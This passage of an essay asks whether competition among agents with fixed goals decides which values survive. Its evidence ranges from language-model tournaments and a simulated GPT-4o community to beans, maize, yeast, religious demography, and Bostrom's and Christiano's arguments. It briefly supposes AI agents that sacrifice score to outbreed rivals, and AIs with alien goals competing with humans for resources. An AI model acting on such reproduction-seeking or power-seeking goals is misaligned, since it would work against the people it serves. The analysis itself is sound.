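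The unchanged population in the fourth row shows that the differences between types were moderate, but says very little about where the population would have ended up after more than five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a 25 per cent chance of ending as a balancing point between cooperative and exploitative strategies. But with two copies of each type and rounding to whole agents, a type gains a third copy only if its score is about 12 per cent above average, and loses one only if its score is about 13 per cent below. Axelrod let shares take any value, and under his rule a steady 12 per cent advantage would multiply the ratio between two types by nearly 300 in fifty generations.

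Each core set-up also ran only once, and a type with two copies can easily do well for a while by chance. I trust the collapse of the OpenAI model, because the difference in behaviour behind it is so large, but I don't trust the difference between two copies and three.

In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a randomly playing agent back into the population in every phase, which they call mutation. The agent was already in the starting population, so this kept an existing type from dying out but did not add a new one.

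Whether the types were fixed depends on what counts as a type. The models' weights didn't change between phases, and all copies of a model were identical, but their play did change. The newer Gemini model cooperated on 85 per cent of its moves when matches were long and on almost none when they were short. The prompt told every model to maximise its total score, so the tournaments selected among ways of pursuing one goal, as markets do among trading algorithms, rather than among different goals. The models were also small and are now several generations old, so their particular habits are probably of historical interest only.

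### A community with assigned values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did vary the goals in *Human Values Matter*. They built CIVA, a simulated community of 25 residents, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every day each resident picks one of three factories to work in, shares its output equally with the other workers there, and must consume about one unit of resources to stay alive. Residents can also send messages, give resources away and attack each other.

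Resources are deliberately scarce. At full efficiency, the factories can together produce 25 units a day, but efficiency depends on the number of workers. With the residents spread evenly, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives about 17 units for 25 people. Each resident starts with roughly eight units in reserve, which gives them some time to organise.

The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values at a time. They gave the prompt to 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the residents and compared the results with a community that didn't get it.

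Removing benevolence or security from everyone soon made the population collapse. Strengthening the desire for power kept the population low. Removing respect for tradition surprisingly produced a short boom. The outcome shifted sharply once about a quarter of residents lacked benevolence, or once about three quarters had a stronger desire for power.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far the population could fall from its stable level before it would tend to keep falling. The margin was about 19 residents without any prompt and about five when nobody was benevolent.

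This is good evidence that the mix of values affects how a community does, but poor evidence about which values gain share, because the main measure is total population. If benevolent residents give resources to residents who never give anything back, a community with more benevolent members could be larger and safer while its benevolent share shrinks. Selection within the community would then work against the value that keeps it alive. Testing this would require starting with a mixed community and counting the survivors and newcomers of each type.

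The values weren't really fixed either, because all the residents had the same weights and a resident's type existed only in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues say that prompting produces "probabilistic, transient behavioral biases". A resident could drift away from its assigned value after a hard week, and the population figures would look the same as if it had died and a resident of another type had replaced it.

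### Pure lines of beans

Biologists can work with types that copy themselves far more reliably than a prompted model keeps its values. Bean plants normally fertilise themselves. After many generations, a plant's two sets of genes are nearly identical, so its offspring are almost copies of it. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen called the descendants of one such plant a *pure line*.

Johannsen wanted to test Francis Galton's idea about how far offspring fall back towards the average of their population. He isolated 19 lines from commercial seed of a variety called Princess. According to the teaching notes *pure line selection*, their average seed weights ranged from 350 to 640 milligrams.

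A farmer who sows a mixture of lines and always keeps the heaviest seeds will end up mostly with the heaviest line, and the average seed weight will climb towards 640 milligrams. Selection within a single line has no such effect. According to the teaching site LON-CAPA, Johannsen sowed the lightest and heaviest seeds of a line for several generations, and the line's average weight stayed the same. A heavy seed in a pure line was heavy because of its position in the pod or its parent plant's food supply, and its offspring didn't inherit either of those.

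The Price equation describes this as the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. Suppose a breeder takes a line whose seeds average 640 milligrams and sows only those that weigh 700. The selection term is +60 because only the heavy seeds become parents. The offspring average 640 again, so the transmission term is −60, and the average does not change despite the strong selection.

Selection on a mixture of pure lines can therefore raise the average seed weight only to the average of the heaviest line, even though many individual seeds weigh more. Johannsen's experiment is a real test of the idea that selection needs inherited differences because his beans could have changed and didn't, whereas Axelrod's programs stayed the same because the computer had no instruction to alter them.

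The test has to be fairly short, however, because pure lines accumulate new differences over time, sometimes quickly. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* describes work on canola plants that began with two identical sets of genes, so there should have been no heritable differences to select. After five generations of selection for how intensely the plants respire, respiration had changed significantly. The probable cause was new heritable changes in how genes are switched on and off, with no change in the genes' sequence.

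### Maize that passed its founders

In 1896, C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the protein and oil in its kernels. *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds* reports that the protein lines began with the ears of the variety Burr's White that were highest and lowest in protein. Hopkins's successors continued the selection for more than a century, at one generation a year, without bringing in outside plants.

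| | Range at the start | High line after 100 generations | Low line after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

These figures come from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. The high-protein line exceeded its starting range early. A 1915 notice, *The Effects of Selection*, already reported 14.83 per cent protein. If the best founders had only produced copies of themselves, as Johannsen's beans did, protein would have stopped at around 12 per cent.

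Maize plants normally fertilise each other, and their offspring get a new combination of genes. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 places in the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines, and that none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it.

A simplified case shows how much recombination can add. Suppose 50 genes each come in a high-oil and a low-oil version, and each plant gets one version of each gene at random, with equal odds. An average plant has 25 high-oil versions, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the best of a thousand founders has about 36. The chance that any given founder has all 50 is about one in a thousand trillion. The population can never get past 36 with exact copying, but recombination can bring it to 50 using only versions that were present at the start.

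There is good evidence that the maize lines kept a lot of unused variation. After 48 generations of selection for low oil and low protein, breeders began selecting some of the plants for high oil and protein instead. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* notes that both rose again quickly. Decades of selection had made the gene variants for high oil and protein rarer without eliminating them. The low lines eventually stopped responding to selection, but the low-oil line could hardly go lower because its oil content was already close to zero.

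Recombination may not explain the whole response. A hundred generations is long enough for new mutations to contribute, and *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* allows for that. The experiment can't show how much recombination and mutation each contributed, because nobody could read the plants' genes for most of its history.

Under the broad definition of mutation used for the Price equation, recombination counts as mutation because offspring differ from their parents, even though the parts are copied faithfully and only the combinations are new. Value systems could change in the same way. Suppose there are twenty possible goals and an agent may have any set of them. Technology that protected each goal from corruption would prevent new goals from appearing, but it would still allow about a million combinations. If agents can merge, or build successors that take some goals from each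 of two parents, combinations that no agent held at the start can appear and grow. Goal preservation therefore limits selection to the starting types only if it preserves whole sets of goals.

### The same game with recombination

Axelrod later tried recombination on the prisoner's dilemma itself. *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) represents each strategy as a string of 70 letters, each C for cooperate or D for defect. Sixty-four letters give the reply to every possible history of the last three moves, and the other six get the game started. This allows about $10^{21}$ strategies. Axelrod began with 20 random strings and had them play eight fixed programs that stood in for the second tournament. The better strings had more offspring. Each offspring combined pieces of two parents, and about half also had a random change.

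He ran this 40 times, for 50 generations each. In most runs, the population ended up playing much like Tit for Tat, and about as well. In 11 runs, the typical member did substantially better than Tit for Tat. These strategies defected on the first move, used the reply to identify the opponent, then switched to cooperating with opponents that would retaliate and exploited one that wouldn't. No program in the original tournament had done this. Such populations were half as likely to appear when each offspring had one parent and varied only by mutation.

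However, the eight opponents had fixed shares. Axelrod points out that in an ecological simulation the new strategies would wipe out the opponent they were exploiting and lose their advantage, as Harrington's program did. So recombination found better strategies for a fixed mix of opponents, but not necessarily strategies that would last if the mix could change.

### Yeast with barcodes

Yeast experiments show how quickly new mutations can matter. In a method that Sasha Levy and colleagues introduced in 2015, biologists insert a barcode, a short random stretch of DNA, into each of a great many otherwise identical cells and grow them together in one flask. Every descendant inherits its ancestor's barcode, so the biologists can measure each lineage's share by sequencing samples at intervals. Fasanello, Liu and colleagues checked that their barcodes didn't affect growth in *High-throughput analysis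 of adaptation using barcoded strains of Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2020).

The yeast begin with hundreds of thousands of labels and a single growth rate, whereas Axelrod began with 63 types that had different scores and did not mutate. If the yeast copied themselves perfectly, the variance in their growth rates would stay at zero and the labels' shares would change only by chance.

*Distinguishing mutants that resist drugs via different mechanisms by examining fitness tradeoffs* describes 12 experiments in which yeast grew in different doses and mixtures of two drugs. Each experiment began with the same pool of about 300,000 lineages. Together, the experiments produced hundreds of lineages with mutations that helped them grow.

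These experiments are short, but the one in *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* lasted 192 generations, which is long enough for a new mutation to spread. If a mutation gives a 10 per cent advantage per generation and arises in one cell out of a hundred million, its descendants make up half the population after about 184 generations.

Mutation can also change which lineage leads. *Meeting Report* describes a repeated version of the barcoding method in which biologists add new barcodes during the experiment to follow lineages within lineages. They found that a lineage that was falling behind could "leapfrog" to the front through one beneficial mutation. With a fixed set of types and constant growth rates, a slower type can never overtake a faster one.

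The barcode copies almost perfectly while the cell that carries it changes. Someone who tracked only barcodes would see a few fixed types outgrowing the rest and might wrongly conclude that those types had been faster all along. Anyone who studies groups of people by name risks the same mistake.

### Players that can see what is coming

The experiments support the ceiling about as well as one could hope, because a population confined to exact copies never acquired a type it didn't start with. This was a finding for the beans, whereas Axelrod's programs were set up so that no new type could appear. But the ceiling is easy to break. Maize broke it by shuffling existing genes, and yeast broke it through rare errors within a couple of hundred generations.

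We can learn much less from these experiments about agents who plan. Harrington's program could not detect that its victims were running out. An agent with the same goal and some foresight might have exploited them more gently, or protected a breeding stock of them, as farmers do with cattle. Its share might then have stayed high. But its victims might also have noticed what was happening and stopped letting it exploit them long before generation 200. The outcome would depend on who saw further ahead, which the table of scores doesn't include.

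Planners can also copy each other's methods. Axelrod notes that people may replace a failing strategy by trying something else or imitating someone who is doing better. As with hawks and doves, a strategy could then take over without changing the share of any value system.

An agent that took the rules of selection into account might play differently from one that only tried to score points. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, how many copies a type has depends on its score relative to the average. Once only two types are left, as happened when matches were shortest, a type can therefore gain by giving up one point to lower its rival's score by five. A model trying to increase its number of copies would have had a reason to do this, but these models were prompted to maximise their own score, so they had none.

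A better test would start with agents that have different goals, keep those goals fixed by some means stronger than a prompt, tell all the agents how reproduction works, and count each goal's share over many generations. None of these experiments does all of that. The language-model tournaments use capable players that all have the same goal. CIVA's agents have different goals, but those goals may not last. The beans have types that stay fixed, but they cannot plan.

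## Religious communities that grow at different rates

Members of religious communities have goals, plan ahead and try to pass their values on to their children. Some communities have kept records for over a century. Religious communities copy themselves much less exactly than Johannsen's beans did, though a few come fairly close. Pew Research Center (2025) estimates that, worldwide, 10 per cent of adults under 55 who grew up in a religion have left it for another or for none, compared with 1 per cent of those who grew up Hindu.

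Religious communities also differ widely in how many children they have, so they are the closest observed match to value systems that are copied well and grow at different rates.

### The Amish, the Haredim and the Shakers

The Amish are a Christian group who live mostly in rural North America and travel by horse and buggy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their number at 421,200, up 32 per cent since 2017. That is about 3.2 per cent a year, a rate that doubles a population in 22 years. Growth in the latest year was only 2.5 per cent, a rate that would double it in 28 years. But the estimates rely on almanacs, newspapers and local informants, so a single slow year may mean very little.

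Amish families have five or more children on average, at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults, and hardly any outsiders join. A couple with five children therefore produces about 4.25 Amish adults. If a generation lasts 25 years and nearly everyone marries, the population grows by 3 per cent a year, close to the observed rate. If every child stayed, it would grow by 3.7 per cent.

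Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, in Israel, which is 12.9 per cent of the population. Haredi women have 6.2 children on average, compared with 2.3 for other Jewish women. About 13.5 per cent of young Haredim leave the community, and 1.5 per cent of young non-Haredi Jews join it.

Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, put the Haredi population at 1.45 million, which is 140,000 more than Regev and Miletzky's estimate. They also give a higher growth rate of 4.2 per cent a year, at which the population doubles in 17 years, compared with 20 at Regev and Miletzky's 3.45 per cent. Forecasts for 2065 deserve some caution because the two teams disagree even about the current population.

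The Shakers, a Protestant sect whose founders reached America in 1774, are celibate. They once numbered several thousand, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Are Only Two Shakers Left in the World*. Membership had fallen to two before a third person joined in 2025. Sister June Carpenter died in November 2026 (Enking, 2026, *One of three remaining Shakers has died*), leaving two members.

| | Amish | Haredim in Israel | Shakers |
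|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 421,200 | 1.31 million | 2 |
| Children | 5 or more per family | 6.2 per woman | None |
| Young people who leave | 15% or fewer | 13.5% | – |
| Years to double | 22 | 20 | – |

The Shakers raised many orphans, but Commonweal notes that few stayed as adults, and stricter laws later took away the Shakers' right to adopt. Converts rarely stayed either. Brother Arnold Hadd told the Sun Journal that close to 30 people had joined and left during his 47 years in the community. Through the few who stayed, the Shakers have kept up celibacy, shared property and communal worship for two and a half centuries. Loyal members could preserve this way of life for as long as they lived, but the community still needed new members to replace them.

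### Telling births from conversions

Demographers separate growth through births and deaths from growth through switching by asking people which religion they grew up in and which they belong to now. The first answer gives each group's share of the new generation before anyone switches, and the difference between the two answers gives the effect of switching. In the Price equation, differences in births and deaths belong to the selection term, and switching belongs to the transmission term.

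Suppose a tenth of a population belongs to a group whose couples have five children, while all other couples have two. In the next generation, 21.7 per cent of people have parents in the group. If 15 per cent of these people leave and nobody joins, the group ends up with 18.5 per cent of the population. Selection raised the group's share by nearly 12 percentage points, and imperfect transmission lowered it by just over 3.

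Survey answers don't match the equation exactly. If Christian parents raise a child without religion, the child will truthfully report growing up with none. The data then look as if Christians had fewer children and non-religious people had more, so a failure of transmission shows up as selection. Pew Research Center's *Factors driving religious change, 2010-2020* acknowledges the gap and says there is little data across countries on how often this happens.

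A community's growth rate also depends on the ages of its members, which partly reflect how many children earlier generations had. A young community has many women of childbearing age and few people near death, so it can keep growing for decades after family size falls. In China, fertility dropped below replacement level in the early 1990s, but the population did not start to shrink until three decades later.

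A community's growth rate also depends on who counts as a successor. If successors are children, the Shakers have a growth rate of zero or below, and every convert comes through the transmission term. If a preacher's successors are the people he or she converts, the early Shakers grew fast. The equation works with either definition, but perfect copying rules out conversion only if every outsider is already committed to a value system that can't change. This problem doesn't arise for an AI built with values someone else chose, because it had no earlier values to convert from.

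### Why conservative Protestants outgrew the mainline

In the United States, the Protestant population shifted during the twentieth century from mainline churches, such as the Episcopalians and most Methodists, towards conservative ones, such as the Southern Baptists. Dean Kelley, a church official, argued in 1972 that strict churches were growing because they attracted new members. Kelley set the terms of the debate for the next three decades, according to Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004).

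The sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde tested the alternative in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* (2001). They used the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about their childhood religion, current religion and children, and sorted Protestants by year of birth, from 1903 to 1973. They then simulated how the mix would have changed if the two traditions had differed only in how many children women had and how early they had them, and compared the result with what actually happened.

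Births alone accounted for 76 per cent of the shift. Conversions from mainline to conservative churches had not increased, so they explained none of it, but conversions in the other direction had dropped sharply. In a later summary for The Christian Century, Hout, Greeley and Wilde attributed 70 per cent of the shift to larger conservative families and 30 per cent to this drop. They also checked whether mainline Protestants were more likely to give up religion, and whether conservatives were recruiting more people from outside Protestantism. Each explained less than one percentage point.

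A modest difference in family size can change the mix of religious traditions within a few generations. If two traditions start out equal, and women in one have 2.8 children while women in the other have 2.2, the first makes up 67 per cent of their combined population after three generations. Having children earlier adds to the effect. If each woman has 1.25 daughters who survive to have children of their own, a population grows by 0.9 per cent a year when mothers are 25 on average, and by 0.7 per cent when they are 30.

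The simulation is strong evidence against Kelley's account of where the new members came from. It is weaker evidence that doctrine didn't matter, because strictness can itself help a church encourage large families and keep the children. The simulation also can't show that doctrine caused the larger families, since conservative women differed from mainline women in education and where they lived. Whatever caused the difference in family size, its effect on each group's share of members is the same.

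This advantage may already be fading. Fertility among conservative Protestants has since fallen faster than average, even among those who attend church every month.

### When switching outweighs births

Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) provides the widest test, with data from 201 countries and territories. Its rates of religious switching are for adults aged 18 to 54.

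| | Children per woman, 2010–15 | Left, per 100 who grew up in the group | Joined, per 100 who grew up in the group | Change in world share, 2010–20 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3.1 | about 1 | about 1 | +1.8 |
| Christians | 2.7 | 17.1 | 5.5 | −1.8 |
| No religion | 1.7 | 7.5 | 24.2 | +0.9 |
| Buddhists | 1.6 | 22.1 | 12.3 | −0.8 |

Although people with no religion had about one child fewer than Christians and were older on average, their share of the population grew while the Christian share fell.

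The closest thing to a natural experiment is the comparison between Muslims and Hindus. In both groups, only about one person in a hundred leaves. Hindu fertility is near the world average, and the Hindu share of the world's population stayed at 14.9 per cent. Muslim fertility is well above average, and the Muslim share rose from 23.8 to 25.6 per cent. This is what the Price equation implies for near-perfect copying. (Leaving Islam is dangerous in some countries, so the true number of people who have privately left is probably higher.)

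Most of the Muslim gain, however, came from rapid population growth in the countries where Muslims live. Within countries, the Muslim share seldom changed much. Much of the effect may therefore come from poverty, schooling and access to contraception rather than from religion itself.

In the United States, the share of people with no religion rose from 16.5 to 29.7 per cent in ten years, far too fast for births to explain without switching. Through births and deaths alone, their number would have had to grow about 7.6 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the population. Even the Haredim, who have more than six children per woman, grow by only 3.85 per cent a year before subtracting those who leave.

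The switching figures have limits. They describe moves made over several decades, not just between 2010 and 2020, and Pew assumed no switching in 84 places that lacked data, which hold 8 per cent of the world's people. More importantly for values, "no religion" covers people with very different goals. Someone who stops calling herself a Methodist may still want nearly everything she wanted before, in which case the survey records a change of type even though her value system has hardly changed.

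### When would Haredim be half of Israel?

Regev and Miletzky's figures allow a simple projection. At the end of 2025, Israel had 1.31 million Haredim, 6.71 million non-Haredi Jews and others, and 2.15 million Arabs. Suppose first that nobody leaves or joins the Haredim, and that they grow by 3.85 per cent a year, non-Haredi Jews and others by 1.49 per cent, and Arabs by 2.34 per cent. The Haredim would then make up half of the population after about 94 years, around 2120.

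The Haredim have an observed net loss of about 0.4 per cent of their number each year to the non-Haredi Jewish population. Including this loss lowers their growth to 3.45 per cent a year and moves the date to about 2157.

| Year | Haredi share, nobody leaves | Haredi share, observed departures |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 2065 | 25% | 22% |
| 2100 | 41% | 32% |
| 2125 | 53% | 40% |
| Reaches half | about 2120 | about 2157 |

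A drop of less than half a percentage point in annual Haredi growth thus delays the date by 37 years. About 23 of those years come from the slower growth itself. The other 14 come from people who leave, because they and their descendants add to the non-Haredi population.

Departures also change where the process ends. With no departures, the Haredi share approaches 100 per cent. With a steady net loss, it levels off at

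$$1-\frac{0.40}{3.85-1.49}\approx 83\text{ per cent},$$

because at that point the other groups receive enough former Haredim each year to keep pace. The leak between two groups in the earlier mathematical example works in the same way. If Haredi parents found a way to keep every child, they would gain several decades and also remove this ceiling.

The constant rate of net loss is a simplification. As the Haredim became a larger share of the population, there would be relatively fewer outsiders to join them, so their net losses would probably rise. That would delay the date further.

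### Why the growth rates may not last

Family size in a religious community can fall. The Hutterites, who live in communal farming colonies on the North American plains, were once the standard example of very high fertility. In 1953, Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer reported that they had grown from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, a little over 4 per cent a year. Women who had finished having children had more than ten on average. By the early twenty-first century, Hutterite families had about half as many children, as people married later and more of them used birth control. At the old growth rate there would have been about 165,000 Hutterites by 2020, but there were roughly a third as many.

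Israel's own history is a stronger warning against extrapolating fertility trends. For most of the 1970s, Arab fertility in Israel was higher than Haredi fertility, and in 1973 it was 6.2 children per woman. A demographer who extended that decade's trends would have picked Arabs as the group most likely to become the majority. Arab fertility has since fallen to 2.6. Haredi fertility rose from 4.8 in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, then fell to 6.2.

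Regev and Miletzky suggest that housing costs, women's careers and cuts in child allowances may have contributed to the recent fall in Haredi fertility. In their lowest scenario, Haredi women average five children and the Haredim number 3.8 million in 2065. If growth continued at that scenario's rate, the Haredim would take about 300 years to reach half of the population, or about 190 if Arab growth slowed to the rate of non-Haredi Jews. A fall of about one child per woman therefore delays a Haredi half far more than departures do.

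One reply is that the communities with the most children will make up a growing share of the whole. Hasidic women, who belong to one of the main Haredi streams, have 7 children on average, compared with 5.3 in the Sephardic stream. There are fewer Hasidim than Sephardic Haredim, but if nobody switched streams, the next generation would contain about six Hasidim for every five Sephardim. This would slow the fall in average Haredi fertility, but it couldn't stop the fall if fertility kept dropping in every stream, as it has since the early 2000s.

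Land also limits growth. The projection with departures puts Israel's population at about 225 million by 2157, or around 10,000 people per square kilometre, denser than Singapore is today. The Haredi cities of Modi'in Illit, Elad and Beitar Illit have already used up most of their building land, and many young families now buy smaller flats far from the centre. The Amish have more room. They founded 43 new settlements in the past year, partly to find affordable farmland, and no existing settlement dissolved.

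Haredi growth also depends on support from other Israelis. Only 54 per cent of Haredi men have jobs, because many study religious texts full-time, and Cahaner and Malach find that Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. There are now almost seven other Israelis for every Haredi. If Haredim were half the population, there would be only one, who could not plausibly provide the same support. Haredi growth is therefore frequency-dependent, like the success of strategies in the hawk-dove game.

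Political power could delay the adjustment. The two main Haredi parties increased their share of the vote from 8.2 per cent in 1992 to 14.1 per cent in 2022, which helps them defend subsidies and exemptions from military service. But the exemptions have made other Israelis angrier, especially since the war that began in October 2023, so Haredi growth may also strengthen opposition to them.

### The same name with different values

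A community can keep its members and still change its values. Internet use among Haredim rose from 28 per cent in 2008 to 69 per cent in 2025. Most Haredi women now have paid jobs, and the share of Haredi primary pupils in state-run Haredi schools grew from 0.6 per cent in 2014 to 7.8 per cent in 2026. Counting only the number of Haredim would miss these changes, just as counting only barcodes would miss the mutations in yeast.

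It isn't clear how much of this is a change in final goals. Regev and Miletzky think the move to state-run schools has more to do with money than with a deep change in ideology. A mother who learns to code so that her husband can go on studying the Torah is pursuing the same goal in a new way. But working with new tools and new colleagues can also change what people want, and censuses don't measure that.

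The Amish figures include only groups that use horses and buggies, and leave out related groups that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish. A congregation that bought cars would drop out of the count even if every member stayed. This definition keeps one visible practice constant, so some changes that would otherwise be hidden appear as a loss of members. It does not track beliefs that have no effect on transport.

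These objections are a much stronger case against using religious groups to predict who will dominate in the future than against the basic mechanism of differential growth. The Amish and the Haredim gained share for decades mainly because they had many children and kept most of them in the community, and it took fairly large changes in fertility to slow them down. A community of agents with fixed goals would not change its doctrine or lose members who left, but it could still run short of land or lose the support of its neighbours.

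### Will the religious inherit the earth?

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that secular people have too few children to replace themselves, while strict religious groups have many and keep most of them in the faith. He predicted that secularisation would therefore slow and eventually reverse this century, even in the West. In related work with Vegard Skirbekk and Anne Goujon, he projected that the secular share of the American population would peak before 2043.

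Trends in the first decade ran against the forecast. The share of Americans with no religion nearly doubled, and the worldwide share of people with a religion fell from 76.7 to 75.8 per cent. Christianity Today reports that the gap in births between religious and non-religious Americans is the widest on record, but that it may not be enough to keep membership stable. Pew's more recent surveys suggest that the Christian share of the American population may have stopped falling, at least for now.

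Kaufmann's argument has held up better for the strict groups it focuses on. Cahaner and Malach find that the number of Haredim grew by about 50 per cent in a decade. The Amish grew by almost a third in nine years, but they are still only about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada. A group that small can double several times without visibly affecting national totals, while millions of moderate believers leave their churches.

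Those departures could eventually help Kaufmann's case. If moderate believers are the ones who leave, a growing share of the remaining believers will come from families whose members rarely leave. The overall rate of leaving will then fall, and differences in birth rates will matter more. This depends on strict communities keeping their children once most of them are online, and on their families staying large. If the secular share of Americans is still rising in the 2040s, Kaufmann and his colleagues will have been wrong about the peak, though the share could still fall later in the century.

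## Whether some values slow their holders' growth

The Shakers dwindled because they valued celibacy, and the Amish grow partly because they want large families. It is less obvious that a love of music or a horror of cruelty would affect how fast a community of machines grows. If they had no effect, their covariance with growth in the Price equation would be zero, and selection would leave both as common as at the start.

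### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could remove the things people value. In one, which he calls the mindless outsourcers, uploads learn to detach parts of their minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. An upload finds it cheaper to hire an arithmetic module than to know arithmetic, and later hires modules to put its thoughts into words and run its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, fall behind those that outsource it.

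This could end in a rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom points out that we value companies and states only for what they do for people, so he thinks an economy without people would be worthless. Minds of roughly human size might still be the most efficient arrangement, for example if a maths module worked well only with a language module tailored to it, but he sees no strong reason to expect this.

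In Bostrom's "all work and no fun" scenario, the workers may stay conscious, but they no longer do anything for its own sake. People enjoy jokes, games, sex and friendship because enjoying them helped our ancestors to reproduce. In a future economy, the fittest way of life might instead be drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their hobbies *eudaemonic*.

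The outsourcing scenario is mostly about how minds are organised rather than what they ultimately want. An upload that values conscious experience could hire unconscious modules to earn money, then spend it on conscious experience. It would fall behind only if it insisted on doing the work itself or if the spending slowed its growth.

### Whether fun could pay for itself

Some worthwhile activities may slow growth less than they seem to. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that only a healthy bird can maintain, and dancing, wit and poetry might be similar signals. If they win allies and customers, agents who enjoy them need not grow more slowly.

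Bostrom doubts that costly signaling will save them. Many animal displays exist to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need to do because they would reproduce by copying. Auditors could also inspect a mind directly, much as lenders check bank statements instead of wristwatches. Costly signals also needn't be pleasant or useful. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs destroyed huge amounts of their own wealth.

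A commenter on Millidge's talk, *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, has a similar worry about affection, play and curiosity. The comment cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who linked art and science to the drive to compress what we perceive. An agent that wanted to maximise compression could do much better by having helpers encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Art serves compression fairly well, but a thorough search would find something that serves it better and that nobody would enjoy. The same could be true of play as a means to economic output.

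Enjoyment of work is more likely to persist under selection than enjoyment of leisure. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book, notes that selection would probably favour minds that like working, and asks whether happiness makes people work harder. If it does, the workers in the all-work scenario might be happy, though their lives would still have little variety.

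### The price of a pleasant life

Suppose a group can either reinvest what it produces or spend it on living well. A group that reinvests everything grows at 10 per cent a year. A eudaemonic group spends 1 per cent of its income on music, games and conversation, so it grows at 9.9 per cent. If the two start out equal and growth is continuous, the eudaemonic share falls from a half to 1 per cent in

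$$\frac{\ln 99}{0.001}\approx 4{,}600\text{ years}.$$

| Income spent on living well | Growth gap (points) | Years to fall from half to 1% | Growth of the other group by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 4,600 | $10^{200}$-fold |
| 5% | 0.5 | 920 | $10^{40}$-fold |
| 10% | 1 | 460 | $10^{20}$-fold |
| 50% | 5 | 92 | 10,000-fold |

These are fractions of income. A group that spent 1 per cent of its *wealth* each year would spend a tenth of its income, so it would belong in the third row.

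The last column shows that the 1 per cent case can't happen, because the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Bostrom himself notes that even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of time, far slower than exponential growth. With the earlier limit of $10^{40}$-fold growth, the group that spends 1 per cent of its income ends with 28 per cent of the total, but a group that spends 5 per cent ends with only 1 per cent.

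Bostrom thinks uploads could double their numbers in days, but then they would only reach the limit sooner. So in a growing economy, pleasures are fairly safe only if they use few resources.

The eudaemonic group keeps getting richer, so it is outcompeted only in the milder of Bostrom's two senses. It could die out once growth ends, or sooner if uploads copied themselves faster than the economy could grow and drove incomes down to the cost of running a copy.

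Suppose total resources are fixed and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. A group that spends 1 per cent of its income on music can replace only 99 machines for every 100 that an equally large frugal group replaces. The gap between their annual growth rates is again 0.1 percentage points, so the first group's share still takes 4,600 years to fall from a half to 1 per cent. Here its holdings also fall fiftyfold, because total resources do not grow. Owners who could pay for both the music and the replacements would avoid this decline, provided nobody took their property. Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority could keep its property in the long run.

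He doesn't object to fast growers as such. If robots that own property and feel nothing added enough to the world's total resources, eudaemonic agents could end up with more resources despite holding a smaller share. Whether eudaemonic agents gain or lose therefore depends on whether the fast growers make new resources available or only reach existing ones first.

### Spending it later

These calculations assume that the eudaemonic group spends on enjoyment while it is still growing. If it instead reinvests everything until growth ends and only then starts to enjoy itself, the gap is zero and it still has half of everything.

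Christiano argued in 2013 that selection need not favour selfishness. Suppose one agent wants a universe full of happy people and another wants a universe full of copies of itself. The altruist would put off making people happy and first gather resources just as its rival did, or join with others to stop the rival. Christiano expects selection to favour patience, as markets do, and to remove preferences about what happens to oneself in the near future.

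He thinks life so far hasn't looked like this because animals mostly follow drives and habits instead of working backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that multiply are those whose drives happen to make them do so. Humans plan a little better, but they can pass on their values only through children and recruits, who end up wanting something else. Perfect goal preservation would remove that second obstacle.

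The drawback of postponement is that nobody has any fun in the meantime. Bostrom anticipates this, saying that eudaemonic powers might cut back on worthwhile activities as soon as they foresaw losing to competitors. The world would then look like his all-work scenario for as long as growth lasted, even though nobody's goals or shares had changed. An agent that valued every year equally might accept a thousand years of this in return for a billion good ones, but one that valued the next thousand years for their own sake wouldn't.

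Bostrom also gives three reasons to doubt that people trading freely would balance investment and enjoyment correctly. Others might steal the savings, the savers might come to want something else, and people might leave the saving to one another. Fixed goals help only with the second problem. The third could arise if a million people all want music lovers to exist in the far future, but each knows that one person's savings will hardly affect the outcome. They may then all spend their money on other things, and the music lovers would never exist.

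### Saving once or saving every year

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano turned his argument into a working assumption about AI. Suppose AIs with alien goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Whatever the AIs do to gain influence over the future, an equally large group of humans could do something equivalent, so humans should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano thinks the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

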